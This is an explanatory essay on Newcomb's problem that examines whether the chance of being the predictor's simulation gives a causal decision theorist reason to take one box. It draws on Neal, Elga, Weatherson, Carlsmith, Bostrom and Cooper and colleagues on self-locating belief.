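# Whether a Predictor's Model of You Is a Place Where You Could Be

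## Newcomb's problem and the argument that you might be the simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose given what they believe and want. You face two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever you find. A predictor with an excellent record has already examined you and forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all of this except the forecast.

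How the predictor makes the forecast may matter. Suppose it runs a detailed model of you, presents the model with simulated boxes and watches what it does. If you cannot tell whether you are the person or the model, your choice may be what causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. You would then have an ordinary causal reason to take only that box. This argument works only if you could be the model, and it is not obvious what would make that possible. The model might need experiences just like yours, consciousness of some kind, or only the right computation. It might also need to copy you in enough detail or run for long enough.

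### Evidence and causes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In a 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner published Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from people who had tried to solve it. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the other 22 recommended cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Philosophers still disagree, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

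The usual argument for taking one box relies on evidential decision theory (EDT), which says you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches your choice, whichever choice you make. The expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 if you take one box and $1,000 plus (1 − R) × $1,000,000 if you take both. With R at 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

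Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. The predictor either filled the opaque box or left it empty before you began to deliberate, and Nozick set aside backward causation, so nothing you do now can change the contents. Whatever they are, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so under CDT you should take both.

| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
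|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both boxes. One-boxers have a well-known reply, "Why ain'cha rich?" Most people who take both boxes leave with $1,000, while most who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000. Several two-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but did not change their answer.

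Nozick uses a medical example to show why he distrusts good news as a reason for acting. A man knows that one of two men is his father. The first carried a dominant gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship, and the second did not. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball. If he picks baseball because that would be good news about his genes, he gives up the life he prefers without changing who his father was. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Defenders of EDT answer that the man's preference for scholarship is already evidence that he has the gene, so his choice adds no further evidence. Neal replies that this answer fails if the common cause works through a person's decision rule instead of their desires.

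The simulation argument for one-boxing starts from the premise that you may not know whether you are facing the real boxes after the prediction. Both sides of this dispute usually assume that you are.

### Not knowing who or when you are

Self-locating belief is belief about who, where or when you are. It can stay uncertain even after you know every fact about the world. In the standard example, from the philosopher David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), two gods know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and therefore know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis held that neither might know which god he is, perhaps because each sees the whole world equally well and cannot tell where he is viewing it from. A god who learned that he was the one on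 the tallest mountain would know more than before, even though he had no further proposition to learn.

A location is a person or process that, for all you know, could be you now. Each god has two locations. If the model in the predictor's computer is a location for you, then you are in something like the gods' position.

Philosophers have long disputed how to spread credence (degree of belief) over the locations where you might be. The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. In the version given in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006), experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and use a fair coin to decide how often to wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again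 on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only one waking in three follows heads. Applied generally, thirding weights each possible world by the number of copies of you in it, and halfing does not.

### The argument

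In the 2026 paper, Neal describes how prediction by simulation would work. You enter an examination room, where the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail. The predictor then simulates your deliberation and the room where it will take place, on a computer fast enough to finish before you get there. If the simulated participant takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box, and if they take both, it leaves the box empty. You then enter the room that was simulated and start to deliberate.

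Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, not on what the system is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of you is conscious, and its thoughts are indistinguishable from yours. So when you look at the two boxes, you do not know whether you are the person or the simulation. Your choice determines which boxes you take if you are the person, and whether the person will find a million dollars if you are the simulation.

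The table shows how much the person receives in each case. It leaves out anything the simulation might want for itself, on the assumption that a simulation wants the person to do well even if the predictor will soon switch it off.

| | You are the person, and the simulation took one box | You are the person, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the person will take one box | You are the simulation, and the person will take both |
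|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer pays more in every column, so a causal reasoner has to weigh the columns by their probability. The bottom row makes this easy, because the gain depends only on whether you are the person or the simulation, and not on what the other one does. With credence 1/2 in each, the expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is

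0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A credence of 1/2 that you are the simulation is natural if you should divide your credence equally between situations you cannot tell apart, a principle Elga has defended. This figure does not depend on which side is right about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that halfers and thirders both split credence evenly between the copies within a single world, and here there is one world with two copies. Halfers and thirders disagree when the predictor might not run a simulation, as with moderately accurate predictors.

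A much lower credence would do. Let p be your credence that you are the simulation. One-boxing has the better expected effects when

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 > 0,

which rearranges to p > 1,000/1,001,000, or p > 1/1001. A causal reasoner should therefore take one box unless almost certain of not being the simulation. Doubts about the philosophy of mind will often not be enough to restore two-boxing. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that a computer model is the sort of thing you could be, and that if it is, you are as likely to be the model as the person. Your credence in being the simulation is then 0.5%, about five times the threshold, and one-boxing is worth $4,005 more. The threshold does depend on the prizes. If the clear box held $500,000, p would have to exceed 1/3, and then it would matter a good deal how you assigned the credence.

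EDT also favours taking one box, by $999,000 × R in Neal's calculation. For a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT treats your choice as evidence about what your counterpart (the person or the simulation) chooses, whereas CDT counts only the effects of a single choice. If the person and the simulation both take one box, the person ends up $999,000 better off than if both take two, or $499,500 per decision.

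This argument does not require your choice to change the past. If you are the simulation, you choose before the predictor fills the box, and if you are the person, your choice has no effect on the box. A causal reasoner can also reasonably be unsure which of two people they are. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student who came up with the argument independently, drew a reply that compared this to uncertainty about ancestry. You might know from family lore that you descend from a famous person but not know whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and that uncertainty poses no problem for CDT.

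Nozick's argument about the friend behind the boxes also loses some force. Neal pointed out in 2006 that if you are the simulation, that friend may not exist. A friend who knew the boxes in front of you were the real ones would still tell you to take both, but you cannot know that such a friend is there.

Some will object that a person who might be the simulation is not facing Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, you know the set-up, including that the predictor has already acted, and someone who might be the simulation does not know that. Neal accepts that one can read the problem this way, but holds that a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible, because only simulation could make predictions that good. If one allows simulation, one-boxing is the right choice under both CDT and EDT. Either way, the strong inclination many people feel to one-box when the predictor is almost never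 wrong is no longer a reason to prefer EDT. In this respect, the argument defends CDT by disputing what your act might cause, without changing the theory.

### From Lewis to Neal

Lewis published both ingredients of the argument in 1979, the two gods example and the idea of prediction by simulation, but did not combine them. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), which appeared first, called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To predict whether Lewis would take his thousand dollars, a predictor could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it does. An atom-for-atom duplicate would do, and so might a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Lewis concluded that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the process may be, since taking it would not affect whether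 he got his million.

Neal finds it strange that Lewis never asked whether he might be the replica, but Lewis's reason for using replicas helps explain the omission. He was arguing that two prisoners, each deciding whether to betray the other, face Newcomb's problem, with each serving as the other's replica. His argument works even with a poor replica, as long as its average reliability exceeds 0.5005, and a prisoner does not normally wonder which of the two prisoners he is. Lewis also stipulated that nothing he can do now affects whether he gets the million, but a person who might be the replica cannot be sure of that.

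In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so that a perfect simulation of you is you by definition. He also argued that the predictor has no shortcut, because you could let your choice depend on anything in your head. He imagined someone who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor named Andrew and some hidden candy bars, counts 27 letters in the words, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Predicting that choice would require predicting the whole train of thought. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", borrowing from complexity theory, where solving a complete problem would also solve every other problem in its class.

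One commenter objected that the predictor only has to forecast a choice between boxes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. The commenter later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew and accepted it. Aaronson replied to the first point by repeating that you could base the choice on any memories you liked. That is true, but it shows only that some people would be hard to predict without a full simulation. A person who has read the argument, accepts it and always acts on it would be easy to predict without one.

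In a note to the 2006 paper, Neal reports that the journal *Mind* had rejected his article on the idea twenty years earlier. He also credits Aaronson and a blogger writing as "Count Iblis" with finding it independently. Aaronson returned to the argument in a 2013 book. In 2024, Cooper and colleagues cited five separate statements of it.

The 2026 paper is the most thorough of these treatments, and the most careful about when a predictor would have to simulate anyone. Neal thinks a predictor could do fairly well with ordinary statistics. In one example, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town, and the predictor reaches 80% accuracy using church membership lists, library records and bowling scores. No part of that process deliberates as you do, so you have no reason to think you might be inside it, and Neal holds that you should take both boxes. But Neal argues that 99.99% accuracy would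 require a detailed simulation of the person and the room, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

Nobody yet knows whether such a simulation could be built. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it, so a perfect copy of a human being is impossible. But thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to you, and that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original. An artificial intelligence running on a digital computer would be far easier to predict because it could be copied exactly. Neal treats that case as a separate problem, in which the right choice may differ from the right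 choice for a human.

### The premises

Set out in full, the simulation argument for one-boxing has six premises:

1. The predictor runs a model of you.
2. The model is a location you could occupy.
3. You cannot tell that you are not in it.
4. You therefore give some credence to being in it.
5. If you are the model, your act causes the prediction.
6. You care what the real person receives.

Premises 1 and 5 concern how the predictor works, and a thought experiment can stipulate them. Premise 6 concerns what you want. Premises 2 to 4 are the subject here. Aaronson supports premise 2 with a definition, and Neal supports it with functionalism. A reader who accepts neither needs another account of when a model of you is somewhere you could be.

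## Subjective indistinguishability

If you can tell that you are the person and not the model, you should be certain that your choice has no effect on the opaque box, and a causal reasoner would then take both boxes. The simulation argument for one-boxing therefore works only if you cannot rule out being the model. Writers usually ensure this by stipulating that the two situations are subjectively indistinguishable, meaning that the person and the model have the same experiences and apparent memories. The model's memories are only apparent because it seems to remember a childhood that the person had.

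A predictor that relies on simulation must keep the model from knowing that it is a model, or the prediction can fail. In the essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a simulated room where writing on the wall identifies the reader as the simulation. A simulation that wants the person to do well will take one box, so the predictor will put the million dollars in place. The person then enters a room where the writing identifies the reader as real, takes both boxes despite the prediction, and leaves with $1,001,000. The argument for one-boxing also requires that the person not know whether they are the simulation, which does not follow from the predictor's need to keep the model ignorant.

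### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) uses a story to address how confident you should be that you are a copy. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force tells him that it has put a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. The Force cannot hurt Dr. Evil himself. Elga holds that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

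Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga replies with the case of O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he cannot tell which time it is. People should normally trust their memories, but not when they know someone whose memories are misleading is in exactly the same state. Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he has to doubt that it happened to him. Similarly, a participant in Newcomb's problem can believe what they remember the predictor explaining, while doubting that they were the one who heard it.

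Elga's principle, which he calls "Indifference", is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world together with a designated individual and time, so it specifies someone's predicament completely. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their designated individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states at the designated times.

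Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat, in a world quite unlike the one you believe in, as that you are what you seem to be, which Elga calls absurd. That hypothesis contradicts most of what you believe about the world, so you can reasonably give it very little credence. The hypothesis that he is Dup contradicts nothing Dr. Evil believes about what the world contains, only his belief about where he is in it. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of those brains are in states just like his own, he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them.

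In Newcomb's problem, the principle therefore applies once you know that the predictor ran an indistinguishable model. It doesn't help you estimate how likely the predictor is to have run one.

On Elga's view, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have been confident that he was one of those brains, and would have refused to surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains due to be tortured if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions more of his own. It seems wrong that the fate of the Earth should depend on who can make more brains, and Elga is not entirely comfortable with this consequence, but he accepts it.

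### From duplication to coma

Elga derives the equal split from three cases about a man named Al, who knows the procedure in advance each time.

- In *Duplication*, researchers copy Al while he sleeps and put the duplicate in matching surroundings. Both wake the next morning in indistinguishable states.
- In *Toss and Duplication*, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands.
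- In *Coma*, they toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes, and if it lands tails, the duplicate does.

The coin in *Toss and Duplication* has no bearing on who Al is, so his credence that he is Al should be the same there as in *Duplication*. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes in *Toss and Duplication*:

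1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either he is Al and the coin landed heads or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, should be 10%.

The first two are uncontroversial, since Al knew the coin's chances and the duplication goes the same way whichever side comes up. The equal split follows from all three. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. Claims 2 and 3 together say that

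P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD)),

so P(TA) = P(TD). By claim 1, tails has 90% in total, which gives 45% to each. Claim 2 then makes P(HA) 5%, and the remaining 5% goes to P(HD).

| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am Al | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| I am the duplicate | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Elga uses *Coma* to support claim 3. Whoever wakes in that case knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is the condition in claim 3. Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should still be 10%. Al knew the night before that someone would wake in just this state however the coin landed, so waking in it gives him no evidence about the toss. Elga rejects the view that he should instead trust his memories of being Al. On that view, he ought to wake relieved and confident that an event with a 10% chance had happened,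 even though Al could have foreseen that whoever woke would be confident of this.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that the reasoning about *Coma* is circular, because it is justified only for someone who already accepts Indifference. Some algebra helps to show the problem. Let *a* be Al's credence in *Toss and Duplication* that he is Al. Claims 1 and 2 make the coin independent of his identity, so his credence in heads under the condition in claim 3 is

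0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This equals 10% only if *a* is 1/2. If Al were 80% confident of being Al, it would be about 31%. Someone who gives their memories a little weight will therefore reject Elga's verdict on *Coma* from the start. Elga mentions this intermediate view and rejects it, but his reason is the one he has already given, that waking is no evidence about the toss. So *Coma* shows that favouring the hypothesis that you are the original has an odd consequence, but it does not refute someone willing to accept that consequence.

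### Uncertain, but not half and half

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that Al has no reason to favour either hypothesis but denies that Al's credence must therefore be 1/2. His main objection relies on the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for giving a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that the question of who you are, in a case like Al's, resembles the question about the nuclear attack, and that Elga treats it like the roulette spin.

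One can represent this kind of uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Al might give each of the two hypotheses the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. This treats them alike without basing a precise guide to action on ignorance.

One of Weatherson's replies to the *Coma* argument is that Al has some new experience on waking, perhaps a fleeting thought about the money supply, and cannot be sure it is unrelated to which of the two he is. This reply is weak because the case stipulates that Al and the duplicate would wake in indistinguishable states, so either would have had the same thought.

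A better reply uses a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Before the race, she gives probability 1/6 to the die having landed on two. She then hears Mack celebrating his win, so she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her uncertainty about the horses now seems to carry over to the die. Likewise, when Al wakes in *Coma*, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his uncertainty about who he is may carry over to the coin. His lack of a reason to raise or lower his credence in heads doesn't show that it should stay at exactly 10%.

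This undermines Elga's derivation, but the simulation argument for one-boxing doesn't need equal credence. As the previous section showed, it needs only a credence above 1/1001 in being the simulation. If your range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, one-boxing has the better expected effects at every point in it, by $199,200 at the bottom and $799,800 at the top. The argument has a problem only if the range extends to 1/1001 or below. A range from 0 to 1 would be an extreme response to learning that a predictor has copied you. With that range, the expected result of one-boxing lies anywhere between a loss of $1,000 and a gain of $1,000,000, so the range alone does not determine which act is better.

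Weatherson also argues that equal credence leads to paradox when the number of copies is unlimited. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years forever. He writes each duplicate's serial number, L, on her left leg and the number of wipes so far, R, on her right leg, both in ink she cannot see. If L is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible values of R are no larger than L, so equal credence gives a probability of zero that L is at least as large as R. The same holds for any other value of L. But given any value of R, the same reasoning gives a probability of one. Morgan can then no longer infer that a claim has a certain probability from the fact that it has that probability given every possible value of L. Weatherson finds that rule of inference more plausible than Elga's principle.

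The difficulty can arise even with a finite number of copies. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again, then either tortures both or makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each Odysseus can reason that he faces a 1 in 6 chance of torture. But Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus if there is just one, two if there are three, and four if there are seven. For every finite total, the proportion tortured is above one half. Weatherson takes this to show that a process that could continue without limit is enough to cause the trouble, even in a world without infinitely many people.

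A defender could restrict the principle to cases with a known limit on the number of copies, which would cover a predictor that runs one model. The defender would then have to admit that indistinguishability is not always enough to fix credence. But equal credence over an infinite set causes problems whatever the set contains. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought it could be rational to give equal credence to every whole number, and he gave up a standard axiom of probability to allow it.

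### When the experiences are not quite the same

Elga's sense of indistinguishability is demanding and creates a logical difficulty. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student named Dakota and puts all thousand people in a ring of numbered cells. The wall colours shift gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. No one can tell neighbouring cells apart, so Dakota should be as confident of being in cell 1 as in cell 0, in cell 2 as in cell 1, and so on round the ring. She should then be as confident of being in cell 500, which is red, as in cell 0, although she can see that her walls are green.

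Weatherson points out that the principle can be repaired by counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Neighbouring cells fail this test, so the repaired principle no longer requires Dakota to give equal credence to being in her cell and being in the one next door. Yet she cannot be sure which of the two she is in, so uncertainty about who you are extends beyond the cases where Elga's principle applies.

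The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on a wider principle in his 2003 simulation argument. Bostrom argued that unless civilisations almost never gain the power to simulate their ancestors, or almost never use it, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. To get from there to a belief about yourself, Bostrom used what he called a bland indifference principle. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes it as

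Cr(SIM | f = *x*) = *x*,

where SIM is the hypothesis that you are simulated and f is the fraction of observers with experiences like yours who are. If you think 99% of them are simulated, you should be 99% confident that you are.

Bostrom started with minds that have exactly the same experiences, as Elga does, and then extended the principle to minds with different experiences, provided that you have "no information about which of these observers you are". His example was a stretch of DNA that some fraction of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. If you have not had a genetic test, your credence that you carry it should equal that fraction. People's experiences differ, but the differences do not help you work out whether you carry it.

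This reading makes the simulation argument for one-boxing much less fragile, because the predictor's simulated walls need not be exactly the shade of the real ones. Suppose one room is slightly bluer than the other, but you do not know which is the simulation. Seeing a bluish wall then leaves your credence that you are the simulation at 1/2. Your experience could instead favour one side, but starting from even odds, your credence falls below 1/1001 only if that experience is more than 1,000 times as likely for the person as for the simulation. A slightly blurred box would not normally be such strong evidence.

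The wider principle does depend on what you know about the model. Because you always know what your own experience is like, you would know you were not the model if you knew exactly what it experiences and that this differed from your experience. When the experiences differ, you remain uncertain only because you don't know which of the two has which experience. This also limits the principle's scope. A later section discusses models too sparse to have evidence like yours. Once you knew how the predictor worked, it might be impossible to mistake such a model for yourself.

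### The dreamer and the waking person

Indistinguishability need not be symmetrical, although so far we have assumed that if the model cannot tell that it is the model, the person cannot tell that they are the person. The traditional argument for scepticism about dreams also treats it as symmetrical. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming*, dreams produce sensory experiences that seem qualitatively similar to waking ones, so you can never rule out that you are dreaming now and cannot tell which of your sensory beliefs to trust.

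The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this inference in a 1978 book on Descartes. Even if a dreamer cannot tell that he is dreaming, it does not follow that someone awake cannot tell that he is awake, because dreaming may damage the abilities a person would use to find out. Being very drunk can likewise stop people from noticing how drunk they are, while sober people can easily tell that they are sober.

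There are two ways to explain how the waking person can tell. One is that waking experience is different from dreaming. Leite, discussing the philosopher J. L. Austin, describes a view on which no dream is qualitatively indistinguishable from a waking experience had by someone whose faculties are working properly. Such a person can then infer from what their experience is like that they are not dreaming. This explains why it would be bizarre to ask "Mightn't I be dreaming?" in the middle of most everyday inquiries.

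On the other explanation, the two people may have experiences that are exactly alike but differ in what they know. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that your evidence is what you know. Someone who sees a hand knows that there is a hand, and so has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even though the brain cannot tell the difference. Weatherson raises this view against Elga. If part of your evidence is that you have hands, you should give little credence to being a handless brain, however similar its experiences. Weatherson does not consider this objection decisive, because he does not argue for Williamson's account of evidence and Elga would reject it.

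He also mentions John Campbell's view that what you experience depends partly on which object is in front of you. On that view, two people looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells would have different experiences, so Elga's principle would not apply to them. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's wider version, where a difference in experience matters only if it helps you work out which person you are.

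The argument for one-boxing requires that you cannot tell whether you are the person or the model, but a predictor can be accurate even if you can tell. Suppose you can tell that you are the person, while the model wrongly takes itself to be the person too, as a dreamer wrongly takes himself to be awake. As a causal reasoner, you are certain that you cannot affect what is in the boxes, so you take both. The model reasons the same way and also takes both, so the predictor correctly predicts your choice and leaves the opaque box empty. A simulation without consciousness may be an example of such a model, if being conscious is enough to tell you that you are not it.

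In Newcomb's problem, the one-way reading is most plausible when the model is noticeably deficient and least plausible when it is a faithful simulation that you know about. Austin's route works only if the model's experience is poorer than yours or its faculties are impaired, and Neal's detailed simulation is supposed to avoid both. Williamson's route is still available, but his view of evidence does not guarantee that you still know you are the person after you learn about the model. People can lose knowledge when they receive evidence against it, even if the evidence is misleading. Someone who sees a red wall may stop knowing that it is red if a reliable friend says a red light is shining on it. Learning that a predictor has just run a detailed simulation of you in this room could likewise stop you from knowing that you are not in the simulation. Elga makes much the same point about memory.

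### Twins with differently coloured shoes

Relying on uncertainty about who you are has a drawback, because a trivial detail can remove that uncertainty. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can cooperate with the other or defect. The table shows the payoffs they use for a related case, where a higher number means a shorter prison sentence.

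| | Theodora cooperates | Theodora defects |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 each | Dorothea 0, Theodora 5 |
| Dorothea defects | Dorothea 5, Theodora 0 | 2 each |

Take the version without the shoes first. Dorothea knows that Theodora decides just as she does, and gives credence 1/2 to being herself and 1/2 to being a copy of herself whose choice settles what Theodora does. A copy of Dorothea wants what Dorothea wants, so Dorothea's payoff is what counts in both cases. If she is Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is the copy, cooperating makes Theodora cooperate, which gains Dorothea 3. The expected gain from cooperating under CDT is

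0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5,

so she cooperates. Theodora is in the same position with respect to her own payoff and cooperates as well. Each receives 3.

Now suppose Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones, and both know who wears which. Dorothea sees red shoes, so she cannot be whatever determines Theodora's choice, since that sees blue ones. Her credence that she is Dorothea rises to 1, the expected gain from cooperating falls to −2, and she defects. Theodora reasons the same way and also defects, so each receives 2.

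The colour of their shoes doesn't affect how either twin decides. Their choices still match, and both would still do better if both cooperated. But the twins are no longer uncertain about who they are, so they no longer have a causal reason to cooperate. The shoes remove this uncertainty only because the twins know who wears which colour. If neither knew, Dorothea could not work out who she was from seeing red shoes, and Bostrom's wider principle would leave her credence at 1/2.

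Cooper and colleagues distinguish an exact copy of an agent, which has all the same observations, from what they call a decision-theoretic copy, which acts as the agent does in every relevant situation but may observe different things. With the shoes on, the twins are copies only in the second sense. If you may give credence only to being someone who shares your observations, there can be fewer people you might be than people whose choices depend on yours. CDT can then recommend something other than the *ex ante* optimal policy, the way of acting with the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins. Cooper and colleagues therefore leave observations out of their main framework, so that an agent can give credence to being something that acts as she does even if it sees different shoes. A later section discusses what that credence could mean.

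### Carlsmith's case against relying on uncertainty

Carlsmith agrees that you should take one box, but he thinks CDT is wrong and that uncertainty about who you are cannot save it. He gives four reasons.

Carlsmith first supposes that the simulation cares only about itself and knows that the predictor will switch it off once it has chosen, so neither choice can benefit it. You are equally likely to be the person or the simulation, and in either case you care only about what happens to you. One-boxing then gains you nothing if you are the simulation and loses you $1,000 if you are the person, so on average it is worth $500 less than two-boxing, whatever you expect your counterpart to do. Carlsmith argues that saying the simulation ought to care about the person criticises its preferences rather than its choice, and that decision theory normally takes preferences as given. He accepts that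 CDT can recommend one-boxing to someone who would care about the person even if they were the simulation. His objection therefore limits the argument to such people, which the argument's sixth premise already does.

Self-interest matters more in the case that Carlsmith finds most persuasive against CDT. You are a deterministic computer program, and the authorities have made a perfect copy of you, placed it far away, and given you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. You will both do the same thing, so you will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. If you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same words will appear on your copy's. Under CDT, each program should keep the $1,000, because neither can causally affect what the other sends. This holds even if you have no idea which program you are, because either way you care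 only about your own money and sending costs you $1,000.

Carlsmith also considers copies that know which one they are, for example because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. The authorities might even have changed the copy's values, so that you want to create flourishing utopias and it wants to make paperclips. He thinks you should still cooperate as long as your choices are closely enough linked and you both gain enough from cooperating. Like the coloured shoes, these cases are a problem for anyone who hopes to justify cooperation solely by uncertainty about which one you are.

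His third reason is that a predictor may not need to simulate you. It could forecast your choice from your genes, or from watching many people who resemble you. Neal recommends two-boxing against such predictors, so this is an objection only for someone who already thinks one-boxing is right in those cases too. The twins are a harder problem, because even some readers who would take both boxes from a good predictor may find it absurd to defect against a perfect copy. These cases show that uncertainty about who you are cannot make CDT agree with EDT in general. They do not refute Neal's narrower claim that a causal reasoner who might be a faithful simulation, and who cares about the person being simulated, should take one box.

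Carlsmith adds that thoughts about being a simulation do not seem to drive his own conviction about one-boxing. He imagines practising with play money and finding that the opaque box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both, however elaborately he tries to trick the predictor. When the real boxes arrive, he expects to feel that he can simply choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000, without asking whether he is in a simulation. This is some evidence about why people favour one-boxing, and it weakens Neal's suggestion that the possibility of being a simulation can explain its appeal. It is poor evidence about whether the simulation argument is sound, since an argument can give someone a good reason that never occurred to them. Carlsmith also concedes that the play-money test is most convincing when the predictor can follow his every whim and trick, which seems to require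 a very detailed model of him.

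## Being unsure which copy you are, or being all of them

Suppose the predictor's copy is perfect, so you could not tell from your experience whether you are the person or the simulation, and you want the person to do well either way. It is still not obvious what "I might be the simulation" means. On the uncertainty view, which Neal holds, there are two individuals and you do not know which one you are. On the multiple-location view, "you" refers to both of them for as long as their experiences match, so there is nothing to be unsure about. Others accept that you are one of the two but deny that your being one rather than the other has a probability.

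On the uncertainty view, your choice determines either what the person does or what the predictor predicts, but not both. The expected gain of $499,500 from one-boxing was therefore an average over these two cases.

### One mind in two places

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested the multiple-location view to Carlsmith in notes on Carlsmith's essay. Soares guesses that if two identical copies of you are in rooms so alike that they will always make the same observations, both are you. No fact beyond the physical facts makes one of them the real you. This conflicts with the lesson Lewis drew from his example of the two gods.

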